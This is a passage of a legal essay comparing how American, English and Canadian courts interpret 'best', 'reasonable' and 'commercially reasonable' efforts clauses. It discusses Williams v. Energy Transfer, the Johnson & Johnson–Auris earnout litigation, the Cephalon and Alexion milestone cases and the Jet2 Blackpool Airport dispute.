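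Courts have less need to enforce an upper limit on effort. Falstaff was spending its own money on Ballantine, so it had reason not to overspend, and no judge had to tell it when to stop. An agent with no interests of its own would lack that restraint.

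## Whether best, reasonable and commercially reasonable efforts differ

If "best efforts" means all reasonable efforts, it is hard to see how "reasonable efforts" could mean anything different. Commercial lawyers still negotiate as though each phrase required a different level of effort. Most American judges treat the phrases as synonyms, while English and Canadian judges recognize at least two levels.

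### The lawyers' ladder

The best-known version of the lawyers' view is in the American Bar Association's model agreement for buying a company's shares. The commentary in its 2010 edition ranks five phrases from most to least demanding.

| Phrase | What it requires, on this view |
|---|---|
| Best efforts | Essentially everything in the party's power, such as spending significant sums or management time to obtain consents |
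| Reasonable best efforts | Somewhat less, though possibly still substantial effort |
| Reasonable efforts | Nothing beyond what is typical in the circumstances |
| Commercially reasonable efforts | No step that would harm the party commercially, including significant unforeseen spending of money or management time |
| Good faith efforts | Honesty and reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, which the law requires anyway |

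*Interpreting and Drafting Efforts Provisions* (Adams, 2019) quotes the caveat from the committee behind the commentary that "some practitioners ascribe" the meanings in this list to the phrases, and its warning that courts have been inconsistent. Later writers, including Thau, often omit the caveat and present the list as the committee's own definitions.

The five steps also don't measure the same thing. Suppose a tenant needs its landlord's consent to transfer a lease. Visiting the landlord in person would cost almost nothing, but tenants rarely do it. "Reasonable efforts" doesn't require the visit, because it isn't typical. "Commercially reasonable efforts" is supposed to be less demanding, but it might require the visit, because it excludes only actions that would do commercial harm.

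Thau supports ranking the standards but reverses the order of these two, putting "commercially reasonable efforts" above "reasonable efforts." His model definition of "commercially reasonable efforts" requires reasonable efforts plus anything more that the industry customarily expects. A lawyer who negotiates a change from "reasonable" to "commercially reasonable" could therefore lighten the client's duty or increase it, depending on which ranking the judge uses.

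### Delaware and New York

Delaware's courts have great influence here because many large companies choose Delaware law for their mergers. Their main decision on efforts clauses is *Williams v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2017).

Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, agreed to acquire its rival Williams. The merger could close only if Energy Transfer's tax lawyers gave a formal opinion that part of the deal would be tax-free. Energy Transfer promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain the opinion and "reasonable best efforts" to complete the merger. Energy prices then collapsed, Energy Transfer wanted to get out of the deal, and its lawyers concluded they could not give the opinion. Williams complained that Energy Transfer had done too little to obtain the opinion.

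The Delaware Supreme Court held that the promises required action, whereas the trial judge had treated them mainly as a ban on obstructing the deal. The Supreme Court read both phrases as obliging a party "to take all reasonable steps to solve problems and consummate the transaction", and drew no distinction between them.

The court also held that once one side shows that the other broke its efforts promise, the party in breach must prove that the breach did not materially contribute to the failure of the deal. This is sensible because the party that neglected the work created the uncertainty about what the work would have achieved. Williams still lost, because the majority thought the trial judge's findings showed that Energy Transfer's conduct had not contributed to the lawyers' refusal.

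Chief Justice Leo Strine dissented. He ranked "commercially reasonable efforts" slightly below "best efforts", which he said could require "extreme measures". But in an earlier case he had adopted Boudin's view that best efforts cannot mean everything possible under the sun, so it is unclear how far apart he thought the two standards were.

Laster (2018), in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, applied the *Williams* test to a contract with three kinds of promise. Akorn, a generic drug maker, had promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to run its business in the ordinary course until Fresenius bought it. Both companies had promised "reasonable best efforts" to complete the merger. Fresenius had also promised to take all actions necessary for antitrust approval, with no mention of efforts. Lawyers call that a "hell-or-high-water" clause.

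Laster held that both efforts phrases required all reasonable steps. Akorn had fallen well short. It cancelled regular audits at four sites, its managers told the IT department to spend nothing on data-integrity projects, and its head of quality sent the drug regulator fabricated data. But the efforts wording protected Akorn when someone destroyed a laboratory instrument's database and its backup. Laster found no breach there because the loss was unexpected and outside Akorn's control.

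Fresenius spent about a week in February 2018 pursuing an antitrust strategy that fell short of its unqualified "hell-or-high-water" promise. Laster found that this breached the promise, though not materially, and did not breach "reasonable best efforts". In this contract, it mattered whether a promise had an efforts qualifier, but not which one.

The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision that December, in an order signed by Strine. But the order adds little authority on what the phrases mean. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Akorn* (2018), Fresenius did not contest the *Williams* definition, and neither side's briefs discussed how the phrases might differ. *‘Reasonable Efforts’ Clauses in Delaware* (Micheletti and Atkins, 2018) summarizes Laster's position as "one size fits all", at least for clauses that include some form of the word "reasonable". Neither case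 concerned a promise of plain "best efforts".

New York's courts reach a similar result. A federal judge wrote in *Soroof v. GE Fuel Cell* (2012) that the state's courts use "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" interchangeably. In *Holland Loader v. FLSmidth* (2018), another judge held that "commercially reasonable efforts" requires at least "some conscious exertion", but not so much that it jeopardizes the promisor's business. Thau points out that New York judges describe "best efforts" in nearly the same way, since *Bloor* lets a promisor consider its own interests. But in *Rex Medical v. Angiotech* (2010), a judge refused to consider a company's severe financial hardship, even though its contract required only "commercially reasonable efforts", the least demanding phrase on the bar association's list. The judge told the company to save that argument for a bankruptcy court.

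A few American judges do treat some of the phrases as more demanding than others. Adams found only two such decisions and notes that neither judge gave reasons. Thau found several more. In one, the *Hyman Companies* bankruptcy (2010), the parties had amended a clause from "reasonable efforts" to "best efforts", and the judge inferred that they meant to raise the duty. The new wording deserved some weight, because parties who replace one word with another probably want something to change, even if they haven't agreed how much.

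### One reasonable course or all of them

English judges did not distinguish "best endeavours" from "reasonable endeavours" until the mid-1980s, according to Adams. In a 1980 case about permission to export, one judge wrote that he could not see how best endeavours differed from doing all that can reasonably be expected. A 1986 decision suggested a scale with "all reasonable endeavours" in the middle. The clearest explanation of the scale came in 2007, in a dispute over a power contract.

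Huntsman bought a chemicals business in Cumbria from Rhodia. A power company, Cogen, supplied the site with steam and electricity under a contract that ran until 2009. Huntsman and Rhodia both promised "reasonable endeavours" to persuade Cogen to accept a Huntsman company as its customer in Rhodia's place. Huntsman proposed a newly formed subsidiary with no published accounts, and Cogen asked for a guarantee. Huntsman sent financial information but never offered the guarantee, and in March 2004 it stopped performing the contract. Cogen later claimed £14.8 million from Rhodia.

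Flaux (2007), in *Rhodia International Holdings Ltd. Rhodia UK Ltd. v Huntsman International Llc*, reasoned that there may be several reasonable ways to pursue a goal. "Reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to take one of them, whereas "best endeavours" probably requires all of them. For example, a developer seeking planning permission might redesign the building or negotiate with neighbours who object. On this reading, reasonable endeavours would let the developer choose between these, while best endeavours would require it to try both.

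The law firm Pinsent Masons called this distinction crucial to the case, but Flaux was not convinced that it made much difference on the facts. He agreed that Huntsman owed the lesser duty but still ruled against it. The contract required a Huntsman company of sufficient worth to make a direct promise to Cogen if Cogen reasonably asked for one. Flaux held that a party must take any step the contract specifies, even at the expense of its commercial interests. He added that if Huntsman had been unsure what kind of guarantee Cogen wanted, it should at least have asked.

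Flaux's test also depends on how a judge counts courses of action. Providing financial information, which Huntsman did, and providing a guarantee, which it did not, could be two separate courses or equally two steps in a single course of satisfying Cogen about the subsidiary's credit. Flaux also endorsed a formula from *Yewbelle v. London Green*, which requires a party to continue until it has exhausted all reasonable endeavours. But the seller in *Yewbelle* had promised *all* reasonable endeavours. Applying the formula to a promise without "all" removes much of the difference that Flaux had just described.

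Flaux also suggested that "all reasonable endeavours" may equal "best endeavours", and he read the judge's remark in the 1980 export case that way. Another judge, Vos, rejected this in *CPC v. Qatari Diar* (2010), according to SCL's *A Variety of Endeavours*. Qatari Diar was redeveloping a barracks site in London, and its former partner CPC stood to gain if the scheme won planning permission. The Prince of Wales complained to the Emir of Qatar about the design, and Qatari Diar withdrew its application. Qatari Diar had promised "all reasonable but commercially prudent endeavours", and Vos held that this required less than best endeavours.

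The rank of "all reasonable endeavours" is therefore unsettled in English law. Flaux himself changed his mind about it. Adams quotes him telling a panel in 2016 that the word "all" doesn't necessarily add anything, which would make the phrase equivalent to "reasonable endeavours". In *Jet2.com v. Blackpool Airport* (2012), the contract used both "best" and "all reasonable" endeavours, and the two sides agreed that the two phrases meant the same thing.

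The leading Canadian decision, *Atmospheric Diving v. International Hard Suits* (1994), is more definite. The British Columbia judge held that "best efforts" is a higher duty than "reasonable effort" and means taking all reasonable steps in good faith, "leaving no stone unturned". The duty includes doing everything known to be usual, necessary and proper for success, within limits set by the contract's purpose and the parties' circumstances. The promisee doesn't have to prove bad faith. A promisor that made too little effort is in breach even if failure was inevitable. To avoid damages, it has to prove, as in *Williams*, that its best efforts would have failed too.

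These courts disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. In Canada "best efforts" means all reasonable steps, and Flaux defined "best endeavours" in almost the same words. In Delaware "commercially reasonable efforts", the fourth of the bar association's five levels, also means all reasonable steps. None of these courts has a stricter standard than that. The English and Canadian judges create a hierarchy by requiring less of someone who promises only reasonable efforts. A company that signs the same "reasonable efforts" clause in London and in Delaware may therefore have to take only one reasonable course of action in London but every reasonable step in Delaware.

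### Should courts grade the phrases?

Thau thinks American courts should adopt the English and Canadian approach. Judges normally presume that different words in a contract have different meanings, and the presumption is strongest when one contract uses two different effort phrases, as in *Williams*. Lawyers who write "reasonable best efforts" in one clause and "commercially reasonable efforts" in another presumably want different things, so a judge who merges the two defeats the parties' intent. Thau also argues that a single vague standard makes verdicts hard to predict, which encourages both sides to risk a trial. He illustrates the confusion with a Massachusetts case, *Macksey v. Egan* (1994), in which the judge told the jury that best efforts means whatever is reasonable, that it equals a good-faith effort, and that the defendants could consider their own interests.

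The best reply is that much of the variety is accidental. Adams has found contracts that require "best good-faith reasonable efforts" and others that oblige a party to "endeavor to use reasonable efforts". Probably nobody had a separate level of work in mind for each. Thau accepts that careless drafting explains some of this, and would let a party rebut the presumption. But his advice to drafters weakens his argument about intent. He suggests that a lawyer who knows the case law could concede "best efforts" to an opponent who overestimates what it requires, in return for a better price. The parties would then have no shared meaning for a court to enforce.

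Adams wants courts to ignore the supposed hierarchy and drafters to write only "reasonable efforts". He argues that a duty to do more than is reasonable would itself be unreasonable. Thau has a good answer. If "best efforts" means all reasonable steps and "reasonable efforts" means one or more of them, nobody has to act unreasonably. Parties who want more can write a hell-or-high-water clause.

Adams's second objection is that nobody could tell how much work a standard higher than reasonable efforts required. Thau replies that American courts already separate negligence from gross negligence and grade the mental states of criminal defendants, and that Canadian courts have applied their efforts hierarchy with little difficulty. Adams sees the negligence cases as a warning, because judgments about degrees of negligence are unpredictable. The criminal comparison is also weak, because intending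 a death differs in kind from merely risking one, while "best" and "reasonable" efforts differ mainly in amount.

Adams also argues that the lawyers' meanings conflict with ordinary English. *Instances of “Best Efforts” and “Reasonable Efforts”* (Adams) describes a random sample of 100 uses of "best efforts" from a large collection of American speech and writing, none from a legal context. The sample shows that the phrase is ordinary English, but not that ordinary speakers take it to mean the same as "reasonable efforts". Thau cites a dictionary that defines a person's "best" as their maximum effort.

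Adams is more persuasive than Thau about how to write a contract. Thau's hierarchy is workable, but his model clauses work because they specify "all" or "one or more" reasonable steps. With those words in the contract, the parties could drop the labels "best" and "reasonable" without losing anything.

### What an adjective tells the person doing the work

Suppose a principal asks an agent to use "best efforts" to find a conference venue. Under the bar association's list, the agent would do nearly everything in its power. Under *Williams* it would take every reasonable step, and under *Triple-A* it would make an honest attempt. The agent can't tell from the word "best" which of these the principal wants, and replacing it with "reasonable" would rule out only the first.

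An adjective like "best" is more informative when the same instruction also uses a different one. An agent asked for "best efforts on the venue, reasonable efforts on the catering" can tell which task matters more, although not how many hours to spend on either. Thau suggests that businesses sometimes write "best efforts" for a similar reason, to show each other that they take a commitment seriously.

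Specific steps are much more informative than words like "reasonable". Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Best or Reasonable Endeavours* draws this lesson from *Rhodia*, where the outcome depended more on the requirement to provide a guarantee than on the word "reasonable". The principal could tell the agent to get quotes from three hotels, confirm that the main room seats 200, and ask before paying a deposit. No list will cover every decision, such as whether to keep looking when all three quotes are over budget. For the rest, the agent needs a yardstick, such as what a competent events manager would do or how the principal books its own meetings.

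## Whose effort sets the standard

An effort standard can be inward-facing or outward-facing. An inward-facing standard compares the promisor's effort with its own practice, so a company must work as hard on one product as it usually does on its similar products. An outward-facing standard compares the promisor with similar firms. Much of the recent law on both comes from earnouts, in which the buyer of a company pays part of the price only if the business reaches stated milestones after the sale, when the buyer controls the work needed to reach them.

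Sellers usually do better with an outward-facing clause. Zurn (2024), in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, cites an earlier Delaware decision to explain that the seller can rely on industry standards and doesn't have to prove what the buyer was thinking. An inward-facing clause usually favours the buyer, who chose the practice in question and holds the records of it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Finds Buyer Failed to Use Commercially Reasonable Efforts*, an inward-facing comparison can also include how the product's development was going before the sale.

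The buyer loses this advantage if its own practice is better than everyone else's. LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, notes that an inward-facing clause can become much more favorable to the seller when the buyer leads its industry, especially if the clause refers to the products the buyer cares about most. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to such a clause in 2019.

### The promise to treat a robot as a priority

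Intuitive Surgical's robot, da Vinci, threatened J&J's surgical instrument business because hospitals that bought the robot also bought Intuitive's instruments. J&J was developing its own surgical robot, Verb, with an Alphabet subsidiary, but the project had fallen behind schedule. Auris Health, a start-up run by one of Intuitive's founders, Frederic Moll, had two robots. Monarch guided a flexible scope into the lungs, and iPlatform was a six-armed machine for the operating room that would compete with da Vinci.

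Auris's managers hesitated to sell, partly because J&J might treat iPlatform as a rival to Verb. In February 2019 they agreed to a price of $3.4 billion in cash plus an earnout of up to $2.35 billion, spread over ten milestones. Two milestones, worth $500 million each, depended on sales. The other eight depended on clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The first iPlatform milestone paid $400 million if the robot was cleared for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure by the end of 2021. Five more, worth $150 million each, required clearance for wider or more difficult groups of procedures by the end of 2023, though Monarch could satisfy one of these instead. The last two, worth $100 million each, were for Monarch alone.

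J&J promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to achieve the regulatory milestones. The parties defined that phrase as effort and resources consistent with J&J's usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential at a similar stage, rather than relying on its general meaning from *Williams*. J&J could consider ten factors in deciding how much to do: safety and efficacy, development risks, competing products, patents, the difficulty of winning approval, the product's regulatory status, lawsuits, recalls, guidance from the FDA, and expected profit. A separate term banned J&J from acting with the intent to avoid an earnout payment and from considering the cost of such a payment in its decisions.

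J&J had presented its own standards to Auris as an advantage because they exceeded the industry's. But the contract didn't say which J&J devices were priorities, and J&J could identify only one comparable product, an orthopaedic robot called Velys, so its treatment of Velys became the standard. J&J had developed Velys by seeking clearance for a simple version first, and had given the team tight deadlines and cash bonuses for fast results.

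### Four departures

J&J never paid any of the earnout. Fortis Advisors, which represented Auris's former shareholders, sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a trial court that hears many corporate disputes. In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, Will (2024) found that J&J had broken its promise almost as soon as the sale closed.

Within days, J&J began a contest between iPlatform and Verb, code-named Project Manhattan. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven demanding procedures on both machines. Verb had been in development for years, while iPlatform was a prototype a few months old. J&J had capped its robotics budget, so Auris's staff expected it to drop the loser. More than 80 of them left their planned work to prepare, patching the prototype with shortcuts that would cause trouble later. iPlatform won, but its progress towards clearance had stopped. Will held that the contest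 alone breached the contract, because J&J would not make a priority device compete for its survival.

J&J then combined the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. Within a year, every engineer in iPlatform's original clinical engineering group had left. The contract allowed J&J to reach the milestones with a combined device, so combining the robots was not in itself a breach. But in September 2019 J&J forecast that combining them would add a year's delay. When the chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was valued lower than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figures improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". Gorsky approved the plan. On appeal, J&J argued that nobody had joined the hardware until late 2021, but Will had found the breach in the decision of late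 2019, which J&J did not deny making.

The third departure was starting with a hard operation. Makers of surgical robots usually seek clearance for a simple device and easy operations, then add features and harder operations. J&J itself had started with a simple device when it developed Velys. The milestones followed the usual sequence, and the iPlatform prototype could already handle basic gallbladder and hernia operations well. But J&J insisted on starting with gastric bypass surgery, which Auris had concluded was out of reach for 2021. J&J wanted a full-featured robot that could challenge da Vinci and sell more of its instruments. That may have been a sensible commercial aim, but J&J had promised to pursue the milestones.

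The last departure was J&J's response to a change at the FDA. Auris had planned to use the 510(k) route, which is open to devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In August 2019 the FDA told the companies that new surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use that route. In January 2020 it confirmed that iPlatform could use De Novo instead, a route for novel devices of low or moderate risk. J&J's staff expected the switch to add about 60 days, and Auris had left five months to spare in the schedule.

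In April 2020 J&J nevertheless wrote all the milestones down to zero, which produced an accounting gain of about $984 million. It replaced the staff's milestone bonuses with a single bonus for a general surgery clearance by the end of 2023, two years after the first milestone's deadline. Executives told Auris employees that the milestones had been "canceled". At the end of 2021 J&J shelved iPlatform without having submitted it for approval.

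### What the ten factors allowed

On appeal, J&J did not contest most of these findings and relied on the ten factors. Its lawyers wrote that a merger agreement "is not a suicide pact" and argued that the factors preserved J&J's right to make ordinary business judgments, so any one factor could outweigh a milestone. It said, for example, that Project Manhattan had investigated safety and competitiveness, and that the choice of gastric bypass served profitability.

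LeGrow, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in January 2026, rejected this reading. The factors let J&J adjust its effort within the range it would give a priority device, but did not let it treat iPlatform as less than a priority device. Otherwise, J&J could do things to iPlatform that it had never done to Velys and escape liability by citing a factor, and the word "priority" would have no effect. The profitability factor would also cancel the ban on counting the cost of the earnout, since avoiding a payment is always profitable.

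J&J's work on Monarch shows how much discretion J&J still had. One Monarch milestone depended on a J&J catheter for destroying lung tissue, and a patient had died in a study of it. Fortis argued that J&J should have started a new clinical study promptly. J&J instead tried to persuade the FDA that no new study was needed, failed, and missed the deadline. Will considered this flawed in hindsight but commercially reasonable, because success would have saved time. J&J had chosen a poor route to the Monarch milestone, whereas its decisions about iPlatform predictably made that product's milestones harder to reach.

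J&J also pointed out that it had spent $2.25 billion on the programme. Will found that substantial parts of that money had gone to Verb and other projects, and LeGrow agreed that the size of a budget does not show effort towards a particular goal. Cost can therefore be a misleading measure of effort. Project Manhattan, for example, took a great deal of skilled work and left iPlatform further from clearance.

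The choice of standard probably affected the result. Under a general test of reasonableness, J&J could have made a respectable case for Project Manhattan, because a company with two competing robots and one budget would ordinarily compare them. J&J had no such case under a clause that referred to its priority devices, because it had never put Velys through such a contest. One project is weak evidence of a "usual practice", though, because J&J's treatment of it may reflect that project's circumstances rather than the company's habits. J&J could hardly object to this, since it had offered Velys as the example itself.

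### The milestone that nobody could reach

Every regulatory milestone required a "510(k) premarket notification", which iPlatform could no longer get for its first procedures once the FDA required De Novo approval instead. Fortis therefore also needed a way to make De Novo approval count toward the milestones.

Will held that J&J had to pursue De Novo approval and treat it as equivalent to 510(k) approval. She based this on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a term that Delaware courts read into every contract. LeGrow describes two uses for the covenant. When a contract gives one party discretion over something central to the bargain, the covenant requires that party to use the discretion reasonably and in good faith, a point for which LeGrow cites *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*. The covenant can also fill a gap when something happens that the parties could not have anticipated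 and did not address. Will relied on this second use because the contract didn't say what would happen if the 510(k) route closed, and the new route made no material difference to iPlatform's time or cost.

LeGrow reversed that ruling because she saw no gap in the contract. The parties had named 510(k) in each regulatory milestone and could easily have added "or any successor or alternative pathway". They had also listed FDA "developments" among the ten factors, so they knew the regulator might change its approach. Her closest precedent concerned a partnership agreement that barred one partner from competing in "Cellular Service". When the communications regulator later created a new class of wireless licence, the court refused to extend the ban to it.

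LeGrow also held that the change was foreseeable. In October 2018 the FDA had told Auris it was unclear whether 510(k) suited iPlatform, and in November it announced plans to modernize the 510(k) programme. Fortis argued that 510(k) had been the only logical route when the parties signed. LeGrow answered that this showed only that a change was unlikely, and that people can foresee unlikely events and bargain over them.

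This is a harsh result for Auris, which had asked the FDA about the November announcement and heard that 510(k) would remain appropriate. But asking shows that Auris knew about the risk, and it still signed a contract that did not cover that risk.

The first milestone was an express condition, an event that the contract says must occur before a duty arises. Courts generally require such conditions to be met exactly. The finding that the two routes were much the same for iPlatform therefore could not justify the $400 million. It showed that De Novo would have taken little extra work, but De Novo approval was not the event the parties had named.

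The later milestones also required 510(k) clearance, but iPlatform could still reach them. Once the robot had De Novo approval for a first procedure, it would be a device on the market that J&J could use as the comparison for later 510(k) applications. J&J therefore still had to make the efforts it would make for a priority device. Those efforts included seeking De Novo approval where the later clearances depended on it, even though J&J would have owed nothing for winning the first approval.

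J&J objected that this plan depended on a chain of optimistic assumptions. It said that De Novo applications succeed about half the time at best, compared with 84 to 86 per cent for 510(k). The finding about iPlatform did help Fortis here, because the FDA had already demanded extensive clinical data under 510(k). Even under 510(k), iPlatform would have needed most of the extra testing that usually makes De Novo harder. LeGrow held that general approval rates did not undermine a finding about this particular device.

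### Pricing a lost chance

J&J might have failed to win the clearances even with full commitment, so Will multiplied each missed payment by its probability of success, using a blend of the two companies' pre-merger estimates.

| iPlatform milestones | Face value | Probability | Damages at trial | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $400 million | 75% | $300 million | Vacated |
| Five later ones | $750 million | 80% | $600 million | Upheld |
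| Total | $1,150 million | | $900 million | $600 million |

As in *Bloor*, the calculation did not require the judge to decide how much effort the promisor should have made.

Will also awarded $60.9 million for fraud, and LeGrow upheld that too. In January 2019 Gorsky had told Moll that the $100 million milestone for lung treatment with Monarch was so certain that J&J regarded it as an upfront payment. J&J already knew that a patient in the catheter study had died and that the FDA had opened an investigation, but it told Auris only after the merger closed. Although J&J had deceived Auris about the chances of reaching this milestone, its later efforts to reach it were commercially reasonable.

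Fortis recovered no damages for either sales milestone. The efforts clause did not cover them. The ban on avoiding earnouts covered them, but Fortis could not show with reasonable certainty that J&J's breach had caused the missed sales.

The parties exchanged more than 1.5 million documents before trial. Will heard 23 fact witnesses and nine experts over ten days, and had 78 deposition transcripts and 6,209 joint exhibits to consider. An inward-facing standard makes much of this evidence unavoidable, because the judge has to reconstruct how the company treated at least two projects. The most damaging evidence against J&J came from its own forecasts and messages. Without them, a year's delay might have looked like the ordinary engineering trouble J&J said it was.

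### An outward-facing clause that let the buyer stop

Outward-facing clauses don't always protect sellers as well as their reputation suggests. In 2010 the drug company Cephalon bought Ception Therapeutics, whose main asset was an antibody called reslizumab, for $250 million plus up to $400 million in milestone payments. Half of the milestone money depended on American and European approval for asthma, and half on approval for an inflammatory disease of the oesophagus.

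The contract gave Cephalon "complete discretion" over development but required it to use commercially reasonable efforts. It defined these as the efforts of "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise", taking into account the work and cost involved.

The oesophagus programme was already in difficulty. In a study of 228 children and adolescents, patients on reslizumab reported improved symptoms, but so did patients on a placebo. Cephalon tried to rescue the programme with further analyses and new study designs, but the FDA rejected its proposals in December 2010 and May 2011. Cephalon gave up in November 2011, shortly after Teva, a larger company, acquired it. Teva spent roughly $1 billion on the asthma treatment, won approval in 2016 and paid Ception's former shareholders $200 million. The product then sold badly. In 2017, consultants told Teva that the oesophagus treatment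 was unlikely to win approval, and Teva decided not to restart the programme.

The shareholders' representatives sued for the other $200 million. They compared the buyers with six large drug companies and pointed out that Sanofi and Regeneron had succeeded with a different antibody for the same disease after mixed early results. The buyers replied that these companies were far richer. In 2010 Cephalon's revenue was $2.2 billion, while the comparison companies' revenues ranged from $14 billion to $48 billion.

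Glasscock (2024) had suggested earlier in *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* that the court might compare real companies. After the trial he found this unworkable, because no other company had faced the same conditions as the buyers and the six companies also differed from one another. He asked instead what a reasonable company in the buyer's position would have done. Such a company could stop if the circumstances reasonably justified it as a business decision, and it could count every cost, including the milestone payments themselves and the other projects it would have to forgo. He found no breach, and he distinguished *Williams* on the ground that parties who promise efforts to complete a merger must pursue it unless doing so would be unreasonable, whereas Cephalon had started with complete discretion.

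One Teva manager had written that the oesophagus treatment was now scientifically viable but that the potential $200 million payment might be its "killer". A decision made for that reason would have breached J&J's contract, but Cephalon's contract treated the payment as an ordinary cost. In January 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment for the trial court's reasons in a short order, *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc.* (Traynor, 2025).

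On Glasscock's reading, the outward-facing standard gave Ception's shareholders little protection. The hypothetical company had the buyer's resources, opportunities and debts, so it was close to a sensible version of the buyer itself. The standard still rules out an irrational refusal to develop the drug, but a sensible buyer will stop development if the drug's expected profit is smaller than the payment owed to the sellers.

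### An outward-facing clause that did not

Zurn reached a different result on a similar clause in September 2024. Alexion Pharmaceuticals had bought Syntimmune for $400 million, plus up to $800 million if eight milestones were met. The product was ALXN1830, an antibody for rare diseases in which a patient's own antibodies attack healthy cells. Alexion promised the efforts "typically used by biopharmaceutical companies similar in size and scope" for similar products, considering the factors those companies typically consider. It did not have to act against "prudent business judgment".

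Like Glasscock, Zurn found no real company close enough to serve as the standard, so she imagined a typical one of Alexion's size with a similar drug. But she gave this company fewer of the buyer's own concerns than Glasscock had. Cephalon's contract had referred to the cost of the undertaking, whereas Alexion's referred to what typical companies consider. Alexion's self-interest therefore set only an upper limit on the effort required, so Alexion could refuse to act imprudently but could not use its private priorities to lower the standard.

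To work out what the typical company would do, Zurn considered the progress of four competitors, expert opinions, and Alexion's own plans before it changed course. Alexion's past practice was evidence of how much effort the drug deserved, though it did not bind the company as it would have under an inward-facing clause.

Zurn then assessed three decisions. In April 2020 Alexion cut most of the programme's funding to protect "10 by 2023", a promise to investors that it would launch ten products by that year. Competitors kept working on similar drugs in the same period. Zurn called "10 by 2023" an idiosyncratic corporate initiative and held that the cut fell short of the required effort. But the sellers recovered nothing for it, because they could not prove that the delay had cost them a milestone. (In *Williams*, by contrast, the party in breach had to prove that its breach had made no material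 difference.)

The second decision was to abandon an intravenous version of the drug for one disease. Zurn found no breach, because delays had brought the intravenous version's timetable closer to that of a version injected under the skin, which patients would prefer. A typical company would have had little reason to develop both.

The third decision was to end the whole ALXN1830 programme in December 2021. AstraZeneca had bought Alexion that July and promised $500 million in recurring savings from the merger. Alexion blamed trial data showing that the drug was accumulating in patients and that their immune systems were reacting to it. But no patient in that trial had suffered a serious adverse event, and the drug was having its intended effect. Zurn held that a similar company would have gathered more data before deciding. ALXN1830 would have been the fifth drug of its type to reach the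 market, and some rivals were more effective. But it had other advantages, and six months earlier Alexion had still been looking for new uses for it. Zurn concluded that Alexion's decision was at least influenced by the pursuit of merger savings.

Zurn found that Alexion had successfully completed the first milestone, an early clinical trial, so Alexion owed $130 million for it. Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach of Commercially Reasonable* (2025) dates the award for the seven abandoned milestones to 11 June 2025. The Delaware Court of Chancery multiplied each payment by the milestone's probability of success, as Will had done, and discounted the result to its value at the time of the breach. The seven payments had a face value of $670 million, and the damages came to $180.9 million.

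The Delaware Court of Chancery's *S'holder Representative Servs. LLC v. Alexion Pharms., Inc* (2026) also held in May that Syntimmune had broken a promise to Alexion about how it made its drug materials, and the court later set Alexion's compensation at just under $12 million. On 3 August 2026, Zurn (2026), in *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, was still deciding how to calculate the interest for a final judgment, the usual starting point for an appeal. The efforts ruling therefore carries less authority than *Himawan* or the J&J decision, which the state's highest court has reviewed.

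### When the promisor outclasses its peers

These clauses differ most when the promisor is far more capable than its peers. Suppose ordinary firms take 30 months to prepare a surgical robot for the regulator. A leading firm usually takes 24 months, or 18 for a priority product, and could do it in 12 if it moved all its engineers onto the project. The leading firm has promised efforts on someone else's robot and takes 22 months.

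| Yardstick | Time it implies | Has the leader done enough? |
|---|---|---|
| What ordinary firms do | 30 months | Yes |
| The leader's practice for all its products | 24 months | Yes |
| The leader's practice for priority products | 18 months | No |
| What a typical firm with the leader's resources would do | The judge must estimate it | Unclear |
| The most the leader could do | 12 months | No |

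If a contract measures effort against ordinary firms, an industry leader can comply without using its full ability. A seller who chose the leader for its unusual strength, and perhaps accepted less cash because of it, would be entitled only to average work. A standard based on human practice would be similarly low for an AI agent that outperforms every human in its field. The seller benefits from the leader's ability only if the clause refers to the leader's own practice, and then mainly if it specifies the leader's priority products. None of the three contracts required the buyer to do everything it could. For example, J&J had to treat iPlatform as well as Velys, but it did not have to take the engineers off Velys.

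Giving the hypothetical firm the leader's resources avoids the low bar but makes evidence harder to find, because the more exceptional the promisor, the fewer comparable firms there are to observe. Even Alexion, which had four competitors working on the same type of drug, had no exact match. The judge then has to rely more on experts and on the promisor's own plans, so in practice the outward-facing test begins to use the same evidence as an inward-facing one.

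An inward-facing test is weak because the promisor controls the standard. A leading company that became slower with all its products would lower its "usual practice", and with it the duty, unless the contract fixed the comparison at the date of signing. The test also gives little guidance on work the promisor has never done. A careful seller could ask for the higher of the buyer's practice for its priority products at signing and the practice of competent firms in the industry. The industry standard would protect the seller if the buyer neglected all its products equally, and the buyer's own standard would stop a strong buyer from settling for average work.

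## Where the duty to try ends

Whichever effort standard a contract uses, the promisor doesn't have to take every possible step. A step may cost too much, produce something other than the promised performance, break the law, or have no real chance of working. The limit on cost is the hardest to apply, because nearly all effort involves some expense.

### Cost to the promisor

*Bloor* did not settle how much a promisor must lose, short of bankruptcy, before it can stop trying. An English dispute over a small airport shows how hard that is to decide.

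In September 2005 Blackpool Airport and the low-cost airline Jet2 signed a short letter agreement lasting 15 years. Both promised their "best endeavours" to promote Jet2's services from Blackpool. The letter fixed the airport's charges per passenger but did not mention opening hours, which were normally 7 am to 9 pm. Jet2's aircraft typically made two or three return trips a day to holiday destinations, so some had to leave or land outside those hours. According to the High Court's *Jet2.Com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* (2011), opening the airport for a single flight cost far more than the flight brought in.

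The airport accepted these flights for more than four years while making operating losses. In October 2010 it gave Jet2 seven days' notice that it would stop handling flights scheduled outside normal hours, and two flights had to divert to Manchester. The trial judge, Mackie, found a breach, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal agreed by two to one.

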